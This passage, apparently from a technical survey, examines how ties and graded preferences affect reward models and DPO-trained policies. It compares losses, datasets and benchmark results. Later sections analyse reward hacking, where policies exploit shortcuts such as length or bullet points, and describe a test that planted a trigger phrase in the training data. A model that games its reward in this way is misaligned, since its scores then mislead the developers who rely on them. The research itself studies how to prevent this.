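*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses human grades of single responses in another way. Its Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model is a language model that assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 9, and the reward is the average score weighted by these probabilities. For a pair, the loss uses the probability that a score drawn for the preferred response is higher than one drawn for the other. If response A gets an 8 with 60% probability and a 5 with 40%, and response B always gets a 6, then A scores higher 60% of the time, and the rewards are 6.8 for A and 6 for B.

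The method so far needs only binary labels. The researchers then add quality levels, with "bad" covering scores 1 to 3, "normal" 4 to 6 and "good" 7 to 9. Training moves probability towards the score range that matches each response's level, while still rewarding a wider gap between the two responses.

The best test with human grades used 31,000 examples of role-play dialogue. Six experts graded the examples, and the researchers accepted a grade only if at least two experts agreed on it. The researchers trained one version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the role-play data alone and another on a mixture of that data and an equal amount of general data without grades. The table shows how often each version picked the preferred response.

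| Training loss | Role-play data only | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.4% | 73.8% |
| Weighted by the gap between levels | 71.0% | 75.3% |
| Scores from 1 to 9, without levels | 71.3% | 74.4% |
| Scores from 1 to 9, with levels | 72.1% | 75.8% |

The second row is a version of the scaled loss, because its formula multiplies the loss by 1, 3 or 10, although the paper calls it a margin. Adding levels improved both kinds of model by similar amounts, so the value of the grades depended little on how the model learned from them. The gains were 0.6 and 1.5 points for the ordinary model, and 0.8 and 1.4 points for the model with scores from 1 to 9.

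For general data, the researchers had GPT-4o assign the levels and checked the answers to maths and coding questions by hand. Adding these levels improved accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points on PPE-Correctness, a benchmark of questions with checkable answers. It lowered the RewardBench score at every model size, by 0.2 to 2.4 points. The researchers attribute this drop to noise in the automatic labels, but it was concentrated in reasoning, which consists of maths and code, where they had corrected the labels. The 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning accuracy fell from 96.7% to 88.4%, while its accuracy on harder chat rose slightly.

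### How the gains compare with noise and data quality

The gains from using degrees of preference are about the size of the uncertainty in a single score. By this report's own estimate, based on the number of pairs in each RewardBench category, a score near 92 has a sampling error of about half a point. If two models made unrelated mistakes, the error on the difference between their scores would be about 0.8 points. Models trained on the same data share many mistakes, so the actual error is smaller, but a lead of 1.2 points is still not decisive.

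If one-grade shifts have no effect, the five models that Afsharrad and colleagues trained with between 0% and 100% of labels shifted are in effect repeated runs, and can be used to estimate the variation between runs. Their RewardBench scores range from 80.8 to 84.6, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so two runs of the same method would typically differ by about 2 points. The symmetric version's average lead of 1.8 points over the scaled loss is small by this standard, especially as nearly all of it comes from one setting, in which it led by 8.6 points. Its lead over the margin loss is more consistent.

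Reporting the best of several scores makes small leads look more reliable than they are. Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates for each loss, tested up to four saved versions of each model on RewardBench, and reported the best score. When they removed 42 training prompts that overlapped with the benchmark, the score of their 93.7 model fell to 93.3. They consider this drop small, but it is a third of the scaled loss's lead over the ordinary loss.

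The ranking of the losses is only partly consistent across experiments. The scaled loss beat the margin loss from both starting points in HelpSteer2-Preference and in five of six settings on RewardBench in the later study. On RM-Bench, with the same trained models, the margin loss beat the scaled loss in four of six settings. Soft labels ranged from first to last depending on the model and dataset. The most consistent result is that weighting pairs by degree of preference beats the ordinary loss, which it did by 0.6 to 1.5 points in all four comparisons of the two with human grades.

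No comparable result exists for ties. Afsharrad and colleagues appear to have included the pairs whose labels average to 0, but they did not train the same models without those pairs.

Changes to the data had effects at least as large as changes to the loss. When Wang and colleagues put back the pairs on which annotators differed widely, their best combined model's score fell by 1.0 points. Using every annotation instead of the three closest ones lowered it by another 0.4. The choice of dataset mattered far more: they note that Llama 3 70B reward models trained on any of three older datasets did not exceed 60% accuracy on RewardBench's harder chat category, while one trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%.

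## Experiments on policies trained with ties and grades

A more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy, so several teams have trained policies directly on ties and grades, usually with a version of DPO. The best of these experiments measure both the quality of a policy's responses and its KL divergence from the reference policy. Comparing quality alone can be misleading because a developer can change it by adjusting β. A method has a real advantage if it reaches higher quality at the same KL divergence, or the same quality at a lower divergence.

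### Clear pairs and near-equal pairs

Chen and colleagues trained policies with plain DPO and with versions of DPO based on the Rao–Kupper and Davidson tie models. They knew of no large preference dataset with human ties, so they built their own.

For Chinese–English translation, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic quality measure called BLEURT scored them against a human translation. The best and worst translations became a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores became a near-equal pair. If the training method required a winner in the near-equal pair, the researchers chose the translation with the slightly higher score. They did the same with a much smaller French–English dataset.

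For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers started with pairs in which people had chosen a winner. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on all the pairs with plain DPO, then used its rewards to find the pair with the smallest reward difference for each post. These near-equal pairs made up about 15% of the data.

The researchers checked this selection by swapping the winner and loser in every near-equal pair. Summaries from plain DPO beat human-written ones 58.6% of the time after training with the original labels and 60.9% after training with the swapped ones. The policy therefore seems to have learned nothing useful from people's choices on these pairs.

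### Quality at a given KL divergence

The table shows the best result for each kind of training, with its KL divergence in brackets. If several values of β gave the same best score, it shows the one with the lowest KL divergence. It leaves out a plain DPO run at β = 0.1 that scored 67.7 on Chinese–English by writing translations about three times as long as the human ones.

| Training | Chinese–English, BLEURT | French–English, BLEURT | Summaries, win rate |
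|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.6 | 74.8 | 37.5% |
| Plain DPO, clear pairs | 67.1 (29) | 76.5 (11) | 71.5% (57) |
| Plain DPO, all pairs | 66.6 (18) | 76.4 (9) | 69.5% (71) |
| Rao–Kupper, all pairs | 67.1 (12) | 76.6 (13) | 68.0% (12) |
| Davidson, all pairs | 67.1 (13) | 76.6 (10) | 71.5% (54) |

Adding near-equal pairs to plain DPO's training data as ordinary wins lowered the best score on all three tasks, though only slightly on French–English. Chen and colleagues conclude that the tie-aware versions avoid this drop and match plain DPO on clear pairs while staying closer to the reference policy.

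The results on summaries support that conclusion best. At a KL divergence of about 6, the win rate was 59.0% for plain DPO on clear pairs, 65.6% for Rao–Kupper and 64.8% for Davidson. At about 10, it was 63.7% for plain DPO and 67.2% for Davidson. The advantage had disappeared at divergences between 54 and 63, where plain DPO and Davidson both reached 71.5% and Rao–Kupper scored 67.2%.

These win rates are noisy. Each comes from 256 summaries, so its sampling error is about 3 points, and the researchers used a single random seed. Changing β from 0.07 to 0.08 lowered plain DPO's win rate from 71.5% to 66.4%. The consistent lead at low KL divergence is therefore more convincing than any single comparison.

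The Chinese–English result is less clear than it looks in the table. Rao–Kupper scored 67.1 at a KL divergence of 12, but plain DPO on clear pairs never reached a KL divergence below 29, because the researchers tried no β above 1.55. Plain DPO's quality had not started to fall at that β, so a larger one might have given the same score at a lower KL divergence. At a KL divergence of about 29, where the two methods can be compared, plain DPO scored 67.1 and Rao–Kupper 66.9.

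On French–English, the tie-aware versions had no real advantage over plain DPO. The Davidson version scored 0.1 points higher at almost the same KL divergence, but plain DPO scored slightly higher on COMET, another automatic quality measure (86.5 to 86.3).

### Why an ideal policy keeps the reference ratio on a tie

Adding near-equal pairs usually kept the policy closer to the reference, even under plain DPO. It reduced the KL divergence from 51 to 15 on Chinese–English at β = 0.5. Chen and colleagues explain this by working out what DPO would learn from unlimited data.

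Let γ be the true probability that people prefer response A to response B. As with a soft label, plain DPO's loss is lowest at d = log[γ / (1 − γ)]. In DPO, d is also β times the log of how much the policy has changed the odds of A over B. Setting the two expressions equal, dividing by β and taking exponentials gives

π*(A|x) / π*(B|x) = [π_ref(A|x) / π_ref(B|x)] · [γ / (1 − γ)]^(1/β)

where π* is the ideal policy. If the responses are equally good, γ is ½ and the last factor is 1, whatever the value of β. The ideal policy then keeps the ratio that the reference policy had. By contrast, if 80% of people prefer A and β is 0.1, the policy raises the odds of A about a million-fold. Even a 55% preference raises them 7.4-fold.

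The researchers prove a similar result for Davidson's model, with the ratio of A's win probability to B's in place of γ / (1 − γ). The probability of a tie cancels out, so two responses that win equally often keep their reference ratio, however often they tie.

A policy that learns perfectly from a tie keeps the reference policy's ratio between the probabilities of the two responses, rather than making them equally likely. If the reference policy writes A a hundred times as often as B, the trained policy does too. A tie label therefore can't correct a tendency the reference policy already has, such as writing long answers.

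The loss on a tie also depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. If both responses became ten times less likely, the loss would stay the same. So training on ties doesn't directly prevent good responses from losing probability to responses that aren't in the data.

### Reward differences on held-out pairs

To test whether the policies had learned to recognize ties, Chen and colleagues built 3,980 clear pairs and 3,980 near-equal pairs from a separate set of Chinese sentences. They computed each policy's reward difference d for each pair, then labeled the pair a tie if that was the most likely outcome under the Rao–Kupper or Davidson model. With their settings, a tie is most likely when d is between −0.85 and 0.85 under Rao–Kupper and between −1.39 and 1.39 under Davidson.

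The table gives the mean and standard deviation of d at β = 0.1, and the share of pairs that each rule labeled correctly.

| Training | d on clear pairs | d on ties | Rao–Kupper rule: clear, ties | Davidson rule: clear, ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, clear pairs | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 | 87.1%, 33.1% | 84.4%, 46.3% |
| Plain DPO, all pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 | 72.0%, 62.1% | 59.1%, 82.8% |
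| Rao–Kupper, all pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 | 74.5%, 71.7% | – |
| Davidson, all pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 | – | 79.6%, 67.9% |

The standard deviation of d on ties was 13.2 after plain DPO on clear pairs, so the policy strongly favored one of two nearly equal translations in most cases. It was 1.3 for Rao–Kupper and 2.0 for Davidson. The average d on ties is near zero for every policy, but it is less useful because large positive and negative differences can cancel out.

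Part of this reduction could be a change of scale, since the tie-aware policies also had smaller differences on clear pairs. But scale doesn't explain all of it, because their differences were about four times as large on clear pairs as on ties, while plain DPO's were about the same size on both. The contrast was weaker at β = 1.0, where differences were about three times as large on clear pairs as on ties for the tie-aware policies, and about twice as large for plain DPO.

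Much of the improvement in classification came from adding the near-equal pairs, even when they were labelled as wins. Half of the test pairs were ties, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Under the Davidson rule, overall accuracy rose from 65.3% for plain DPO on clear pairs to 71.0% when the researchers added near-equal pairs as wins, and then to 73.8% with the Davidson loss. Under the Rao–Kupper rule, the equivalent figures were 60.1%, 67.0% and 73.1%.

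The tie-aware losses removed extreme errors left by plain DPO. After plain DPO on all pairs, 82.8% of ties had a reward difference smaller than 1.39, yet the standard deviation was 4.8. The remaining 17% must therefore have had a typical difference of at least 11, which corresponds to near-certainty that one translation was better. The likely reason is that plain DPO hardly corrects a large difference on a tied pair if the arbitrary label favours the response with the higher reward. A tie loss shrinks the difference whichever response has the higher reward.

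### The missing half-label baseline

The 2024 version of the experiment has no half-label baseline, so it can't separate the benefit of knowing which pairs are tied from the benefit of using the Rao–Kupper or Davidson model. Plain DPO on all pairs is a rough substitute for that baseline. Assigning arbitrary winners to tied pairs has the same average effect as half-labels, but it adds noise that a policy can fit.

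The training curves for Chinese–English at β = 0.7 show how this interferes with learning. With near-equal pairs included, plain DPO made much less progress on clear pairs, and rises in the loss on near-equal pairs offset falls in the loss on clear ones. The updates stayed large instead of shrinking as the policy settled. Half-labels might have avoided much of this, since they produce no gradient when two responses already have equal rewards.

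Half-labels would be easy to test because they work with the ordinary loss. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post that makes a theoretical case for training on ties, suggests adding each tied pair twice, once with each response as the winner. Together, the two copies have exactly twice the effect of one half-label.

The tie-aware versions also treat wins differently, and testing the effect of that difference requires a separate baseline. On clear pairs, Rao–Kupper training is ordinary DPO with a required margin of 1.10, as Chen and colleagues note in more general terms. Training with this margin on clear pairs alone would show its effect without ties. With both baselines, the researchers could have told whether the policy benefited from the extra pairs, from marking them as ties, or from the margin on wins.

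They added two further tests in the version of the paper presented at NeurIPS 2025, which defines ties differently:

- In a translation test, responses are tied if different quality measures rank them in different orders. Chen and colleagues compare the best plain DPO policy on clear pairs with the best tie-aware ones, each chosen from five values of β, and report higher scores on every measure for the tie-aware versions.
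- In a test on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they sampled eight solutions to each problem. If all eight were correct, a random two of them became a tie. The starting model solved 70.9% of the problems, and the tie-aware versions improved on plain DPO, which the researchers attribute to keeping more of the starting model's correct answers.

A tie in the translation test reflects a disagreement about which translation is better. If one is more accurate and the other more fluent, the tie label teaches the policy not to trade one quality for the other. This is cautious, but it differs from teaching the policy that the translations are equally good. The maths ties are much more reliable if only the final answer matters, but they would be wrong for a developer who also cares whether the reasoning is clear.

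### Three-way preferences in TODO

In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the Rao–Kupper loss on general chatbot responses. They trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They counted two responses with the same overall score as a tie. In one example, both responses correctly describe the career of the ballet dancer Ninette de Valois and score 8.5, but the standard binary version of the dataset still labels one as better.

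The researchers varied the share of ties from 0 to 30% and compared TODO with plain DPO. TODO was consistently better at picking the preferred response on 1,500 held-out pairs without ties and on RewardBench. It also did better on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades a model's answers to open-ended questions.

TODO outperformed DPO even when the training data had no ties. In that case TODO reduces to DPO with a required margin, which Guo and colleagues set to 0.5, so some, and perhaps much, of its advantage came from the margin. They suggest that the margin makes training less sensitive to noisy labels, and found that results changed little for margins between 0.1 and 0.8.

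With a margin of 0.5, TODO never predicts a tie. Even if two responses have equal rewards, each has a 38% chance of winning and a tie has a 24% chance. Under the Rao–Kupper model, a tie can be the most likely outcome only if the margin is above 0.69. Because TODO never predicts a tie, its accuracy can be fairly compared with DPO's, as both methods are right whenever the preferred response has the higher reward. But the test can't show whether TODO recognizes ties, especially since the held-out set excludes them.

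The total number of pairs also stayed at 20,000, so a dataset with 30% ties had 6,000 fewer clear pairs. This design is useful for a developer with a fixed labeling budget, but one who already has 14,000 clear pairs and 6,000 ties needs to compare training on all 20,000 pairs with training on only the clear ones.

### Offsets and soft labels in DPO

Other versions of DPO use the degree of preference. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract a required margin from d that grows with how much better the preferred response is. They found that this beat plain DPO, especially when there were few training pairs. The offset makes training push harder on clear pairs. A slight preference gets a small offset, so the loss on a near-equal pair is close to plain DPO's and still pushes the two responses apart.

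Soft labels can do that, but it depends on how they enter the loss. The ordinary soft-label loss pulls d towards a finite target. Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, instead multiply d by 2p − 1, where p is the probability that people prefer the response labeled as better:

−log σ((2p − 1) · d)

The table compares the push on a pair that currently has d = 1.

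| Soft label p | Ordinary soft-label loss | Geometric-average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Down, 0.23 | None |
| 0.75 | Up, 0.02 | Up, 0.19 |
| 0.95 | Up, 0.22 | Up, 0.26 |

At p = 0.5 the geometric-average loss is constant, so including a tie has the same effect as discarding it. For any p above 0.5, the loss keeps pushing d up without limit, though less strongly for weaker preferences. Furuta and colleagues found that training with this loss worked better than training with binary labels, with the largest gains where most labels showed only moderate confidence. Their soft labels came from language models, so the experiment doesn't show that human grades would help as much.

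These results support giving less weight to close pairs. They don't show that a policy benefits from learning that two responses are equal, which it can learn only from a loss that pulls d back towards zero.

### Several graded responses for each prompt

DPO compares two responses, but a developer can sample many more from the same prompt. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) treats these responses like a list of search results and trains the policy with LambdaLoss, a loss used in search ranking. Each response's score is β times the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. The method applies DPO's loss to each pair of responses, weighted by the gap between their grades and by their current positions in the list.

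Plain DPO uses only the order of the responses, not their grades. Liu, Qin and colleagues give the example of three responses graded 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, and another three graded 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Plain DPO treats both lists the same way. With *LiPO*'s gains, the gap between the best and worst responses counts fifty times as much in the first list as in the second.

The researchers trained a 770-million-parameter policy to write summaries and helpful chat responses. They sampled eight responses per prompt and had an 11-billion-parameter reward model compare every pair. A response's grade was its average probability of winning. The new method beat plain DPO and several other losses, and its results kept improving as the number of responses per prompt grew.

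The researchers trained with the same loss on lists of different lengths, which isolates the effect of list size. Plain DPO also improved with longer lists, so some of the benefit comes from having more responses to compare. At a fixed length, plain DPO used every pair in the same lists as the new method, so the new method's remaining advantage comes from how it weights the pairs. Those weights depend on both grades and positions, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

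The two kinds of weight can work against each other. Suppose three responses have grades of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.10, and their scores are still almost equal but in the right order. Training widens the first response's lead over the other two. The table shows how fast its lead over the second grows, divided by how fast its lead over the third grows. These figures are original calculations from the formula.

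| Weight on each pair | Lead over second, relative to lead over third |
|---|---|
| Equal (plain DPO on all pairs) | 50% |
| Grades only | 2% |
| Grades and positions (*LiPO*) | 34% |

The grades alone would keep the scores of the two good responses close together, but the position weights push them apart because the top position counts for much more than the one below it. In DPO, these scores are changes in the policy's own probabilities, so the policy learns to prefer one of two nearly equal responses.

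A method from August 2026 uses a different position rule. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, train models to respond well in languages other than English. For each prompt in the target language, they rank four responses in a fixed order:

1. The good response in the target language
2. The good response in English
3. The poor response in the target language
4. The poor response in English

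The weight on each pair depends on the gap in grades and on how many positions apart the two responses are, with neighbors counting most. For the three responses in the earlier example, this rule initially pushes the second up faster than the first, so the two stay close together.

The researchers trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in five languages, using 3,000 UltraFeedback examples and their translations. GPT-5 compared their responses with those of a model without preference training, and the researchers adjusted the win rates for response length. The ranking method had the highest win rate in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and language. It beat a baseline that combined DPO with ordinary fine-tuning by 10 points on average. The lead was 2 points for Llama 3 in Chinese and 24 points for Mistral in Bengali.

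These large gains don't measure the value of grades, because the ranking method also compared an English response with one in the target language for every prompt, and the baseline never did. The judge penalized responses in the wrong language, so a policy could gain a lot just by learning to respond in the target language. A binary method from 2025 that compared responses across languages usually scored lower than the baseline. However, it always treated the response in the target language as the better one, and it never compared a good response with a poor one in the same language.

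Lee and colleagues also tried other LambdaLoss weights and found that the method still performed well. They take this as evidence that the order of the four responses causes the improvement. They could have tested whether the size of the gaps matters by training on the same four responses with equal weights for all pairs.

### Where the grades come from

Almost none of these experiments used degrees of preference or ties that people had marked. Chen and colleagues used BLEURT scores for translations and a policy's own rewards for summaries. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4, and *LiPO* used a reward model. The order in *Language Chain in Alignment* partly follows a rule that the researchers chose, since nobody judged whether a good English response to a Korean prompt is better than a poor Korean one.

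Grades from a reward model pass its errors on to the policy. If the model overrates long responses, it may give a long response and a better short one the same score, and a tie loss would discourage the policy from changing their relative probabilities. A loss that uses the degree of preference can do more damage. If the reward model confidently prefers a much longer but worse response, the large gap in grades gives that mistake extra weight, whereas with binary labels it would count no more than any other pair.

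The evaluation can share these errors. Chen and colleagues chose their translation pairs with BLEURT and also used it as their main measure of quality. Liu, Qin and colleagues chose which saved version of each policy to evaluate by its win rate under the reward model that had graded the training data. They also evaluated the policies in other ways to guard against this, and COMET gave similar results to BLEURT for the best Chinese–English policies.

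*LiPO* includes one test with human rankings, from the OpenAssistant dataset. But the researchers had to treat a higher-ranked response as certain to win, so each response's grade depends only on its place in the ranking. A list with one excellent response and two poor ones gets the same evenly spaced grades as a list of three similar responses.

### Discarding near-equal pairs or learning from them

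For plain DPO, it is better to discard near-equal pairs. Quality fell when Chen and colleagues treated them as ordinary wins, and reversing the labels on the summary pairs made no clear difference. This supports Meta's decision to discard such pairs for Llama 3. The developers of Qwen2, a Chinese language model, similarly used a reward model to select only the best and worst of several responses.

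Keeping ties seems safe and sometimes useful when the loss is designed for them. It most clearly helps a developer who wants to stay close to the reference policy, as the summarization results at low KL divergence show. A developer who only wants the highest score gains little, since plain DPO on clear pairs matched or came within 0.1 points of the best tie-aware policy on all three of Chen and colleagues' original tasks.

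The extra work needed to use ties depends on where the pairs come from. If people have already marked the ties, using them requires only more computation, though the near-equal pairs in the translation experiments doubled the amount of training data. A developer who samples responses and scores them automatically can produce more clear pairs as easily as ties, and none of these experiments tests whether 16,000 extra clear pairs would help more than 16,000 ties.

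The experiments also provide little evidence about the pairs that developers most often discard. In the translation tests, each pair was either the best and worst of 32 responses or the two closest. Most human "slightly better" labels fall between those extremes. If 60% of people prefer response A to response B and β is 0.1, the ideal policy raises the odds of A over B 58-fold. Discarding the pair gives up that change, while labeling it a tie works against it. Treating the pair as an ordinary win can raise the odds much further.

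A graded loss is the natural choice for such pairs, but it needs testing on policies trained with human labels. MultiPref would suit this test because its annotators marked both ties and degrees of preference. Researchers could keep its clear pairs fixed and train one policy on those alone, another with the ties as half-labels, and a third with the Rao–Kupper loss. A fourth could add the slight preferences with an ordinal regression loss. The responses would then have to be compared at several matched levels of KL divergence, with people as judges, because a model judge may share the errors of whatever produced the grades.

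## Whether learning from ties reduces overfitting and reward hacking

Overfitting and reward hacking both get worse as training continues. Tie labels could slow both by limiting how far apart the rewards for two responses can move, which win labels don't do.

### When a win outweighs the KL penalty

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) traces overfitting in DPO to preferences that look certain. Suppose everyone prefers response A to response B. The Bradley–Terry model can match this 100% win rate only with an infinite reward difference. The best policy then never generates B, however large the KL penalty coefficient β is, because no finite penalty can offset an infinite reward difference.

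Preferences are seldom unanimous, but small samples often make them look unanimous. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose A about half the time. With one label per pair, the observed win rate is always 0% or 100%, so fitting the labels perfectly would require an infinite reward difference for every pair.

The Bradley–Terry model also measures preferences in log-odds. Raising a response's win rate from 50% to 73% adds 1 to its reward, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a policy therefore gains as much from a tiny improvement in a nearly certain win as from a large improvement in an even contest.

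They argue that using a separate reward model reduces the problem. Developers regularize reward models, so the rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO has no separate reward model to regularize. The argument describes the point where the loss is lowest, and training may stop long before reaching it. But the translation experiments suggest that DPO can move far toward that point, since training only on clear pairs produced very large reward differences between nearly equal translations.

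Their remedy is identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. Apart from a constant factor, the loss on a win is

(d − ½)²

so training stops widening the difference at d = ½. At β = 0.1, that means raising the odds of the preferred response 148-fold. If a share p of annotators prefer A, the loss is lowest at d = p − ½. For an 80% preference, the odds rise 20-fold, compared with about a million-fold under DPO.

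IPO therefore limits reward differences without using ties, but, as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes, it gives every pair the same target, including near-ties. This strengthens the training signal on pairs whose true difference is below ½ and weakens it on clearer ones. A half-label would fix this for pairs that annotators mark as equal, because it moves the minimum of the squared loss to d = 0.

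*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises a different objection, that IPO keeps the ratio between two responses' probabilities close to the reference ratio but not each probability close to its reference value. Both responses could therefore become much less likely without changing the loss, as can also happen with ties in DPO.

### Turning doubtful wins into near-ties

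A model can also identify unreliable wins. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) starts with an example of three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. That single comparison favors the third response 27% of the time. When it does, the loss keeps falling as the third response's predicted reward rises further above the first's, and a policy that maximizes the predicted reward produces the third response, whose true reward is 0.

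After each pass over the data, their method replaces every label with a weighted average of the old label and the model's current prediction. All rewards start equal, so the predictions start at ½. If a pair has many comparisons, d gets close to its correct value before the labels have moved much. If a pair has few, d barely moves, so the label drifts towards ½ and a poorly supported win becomes a near-tie.

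In the paper's equations, the strength of this effect depends on how fast the label adjusts relative to d. For a pair with a single label, a win, the label settles at 0.51 and d at 0.05 if the label adjusts ten times as fast as d. If the label adjusts a tenth as fast as d, they settle at 0.84 and 1.63. In neither case does d grow without limit.

However, when a pair has conflicting labels, the equations have only one equilibrium, a tie. If training went on long enough, the method would erase real preferences too, so a developer still has to stop training before then.

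Zhu and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's preference data. They relabeled the pairs with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth, and trained smaller reward models on the new labels. The loss on held-out pairs began to rise after one or two passes through the data with ordinary training, but kept falling with smoothing.

They then trained a 125-million-parameter policy against each reward model. The true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps under the ordinary model but kept rising under the smoothed one. The researchers had saved both reward models at their lowest validation loss, so smoothing did better than early stopping alone.

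This is good evidence that softer labels can delay reward hacking in a language model, at least on a small scale. It is weaker evidence about learning from ties, because no annotator marked a tie. The method softens a label when the model has learned little about that kind of pair, even if the pair has a clear winner. The "true" reward was also a model's score, so the test can't detect flaws in that model.

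### How uneven scores invite reward hacking

The argument linking ties to reward hacking starts from a limitation of training only on wins. Lian and colleagues point out that when every training pair matches a good response with a bad one, the loss doesn't limit how far apart the scores of good responses can be. A reward model can then give some good responses very high scores because of a shortcut, a feature such as formatting that often accompanies quality but doesn't cause it. A policy trained on those scores will learn to use the shortcut.

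Suppose a reward model scores a correct, plainly written answer at 2, an equally correct one with bullet points at 6 and a plain wrong answer at −2. The losses on the two wins over the wrong answer are 0.018 and 0.0003, so further training on these pairs would barely change the scores. But with a KL penalty weight of β = 1, the optimal policy raises the odds of the bulleted answer over the plain correct one 55-fold. If bullet points always add 4 points, a wrong answer with bullet points scores 2, the same as a correct one without them.

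Adding the two correct answers as a tied pair gives a loss of 2.02 on that pair. The half-label then pulls their scores together with a gradient of size 0.48, close to its maximum.

Training on ties reduces a reward model's reliance on a shortcut only if the tied responses differ in that shortcut. If two tied correct answers both had bullet points, the tie would not affect how much the model rewards bullet points. The number of ties also matters. Suppose a reward model relies entirely on length, and the longer response wins 60% of the clear pairs. The model learns to score the longer response 0.41 higher. Adding an equal number of ties between responses of different lengths only lowers this difference to 0.20.

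The argument applies best to datasets with pass/fail labels, which contain no comparisons between good responses. In ordinary preference data, annotators often compare two good responses, and even random choices between them bring their scores closer together on average. Developers who discard all the close pairs lose these comparisons.

### Ties between off-topic responses

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, made ties without annotators by attaching responses to the wrong prompt. If neither response answers the prompt, a reward model that strongly favors one must be relying on something other than how well they answer it.

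The researchers combined each prompt's two responses with four off-topic responses, two from each of two other prompts. These six responses form 15 pairs. One is the original labeled pair. Eight match an on-topic response with an off-topic one, and the researchers labeled the on-topic response as the winner. The other six contain two off-topic responses, and the researchers marked them as ties.

The researchers checked a random half of the new pairs with an ordinary reward model and kept those on which its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. A tie has a target probability of 50%, so it was kept only if the model gave one of the off-topic responses at least a 70% probability of being preferred. This selected the ties on which the model most clearly relied on a shortcut. The training set grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

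The researchers then trained 9-billion-parameter Gemma models to read two responses together and predict which is better, and used these models to label data for DPO. The table shows how the resulting policies did on MT-Bench and on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judge to compare responses with GPT-4's and adjusts for length.

| Training data for the reward model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Average length, characters | MT-Bench |
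|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 33.5% | 2,416 | 7.27 |
| With off-topic losers | 51.7% | 1,722 | 8.44 |
| With off-topic losers and off-topic ties | 52.5% | 1,723 | 8.31 |

Nearly all of the 19-point gain in win rate came from the pairs in which an on-topic response beats an off-topic one. The ties account for less than one point, and the MT-Bench score was higher without them.

A test with a planted shortcut helps explain why. Liu, Xiong and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data. After training, they added it to a random subset of a policy's responses and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64. The model trained on the expanded data picked responses with the phrase less often.

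In the original pairs, the planted phrase appears only on winners. But half of the off-topic losers are responses that won under their own prompts, so they carry the phrase too. Before filtering, the phrase appears on winners and losers in a ratio of about 5 to 4. The added wins have already removed most of the correlation, so there is little left for the ties to remove. The researchers did not repeat this test without the ties, although doing so would have been the most direct check of whether ties suppress shortcuts.

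The expanded data also helped more when there were more responses to choose from. Choosing the best of 64 responses instead of 8 raised the length-adjusted win rate by 15 points with the reward model trained on the expanded data and by less than 4 points with the ordinary one. This suggests less reward hacking, but again the result doesn't separate the effect of the ties from that of the added wins.

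### Ties that target surface features

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use similar ties in a method called Crome. They have a language model list the qualities that should matter for a prompt, such as accuracy, and then rewrite responses to make one quality better or worse. The better version becomes the winner of a new pair. To create ties, the researchers attach pairs of responses, including the rewritten ones, to an unrelated prompt and train on half-labels.

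The ties counteract shortcuts that rewriting can introduce. If the model makes an explanation clearer by making it longer, training on the new pair rewards length as well as clarity. Neither version is useful as a response to an unrelated prompt, so training on them as a tie under that prompt counteracts the reward for length.

A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with ordinary Bradley–Terry scores averaged 79.1% accuracy on RewardBench when trained on the original data, 83.5% with RRM's method and 85.5% with Crome's. Crome's gain over RRM came mainly from safety, where accuracy rose from 73.1% to 84.1%. On the harder chat questions, Crome scored 3.3 points lower than RRM.

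Srivastava and colleagues also trained a version with the rewritten pairs but no ties. Every version with ties did better, both on RewardBench and on reWordBench, which checks whether a reward model still picks the right response after meaning-preserving changes such as paraphrasing. This is stronger evidence for ties than the RRM experiment, but it doesn't show that the tie labels alone caused the improvement, because the versions with ties were also trained on additional kinds of pairs.

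The best kind of tie also depended on the benchmark. Ties under unrelated prompts did best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the losing response to match the winner's content while keeping its own style. These pairs fit the purpose of a tie more closely, but if the rewritten response still contains an error, the half-label trains the model to score the error as highly as the correct answer.

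The researchers used each reward model to select the best of several responses, instead of training policies by reinforcement learning. GPT-4 then compared the selections. The table shows the results against the ordinary reward model.

| Responses to choose from | Crome's choice wins | Ordinary model's choice wins | Tie | Crome's share of decided comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
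| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

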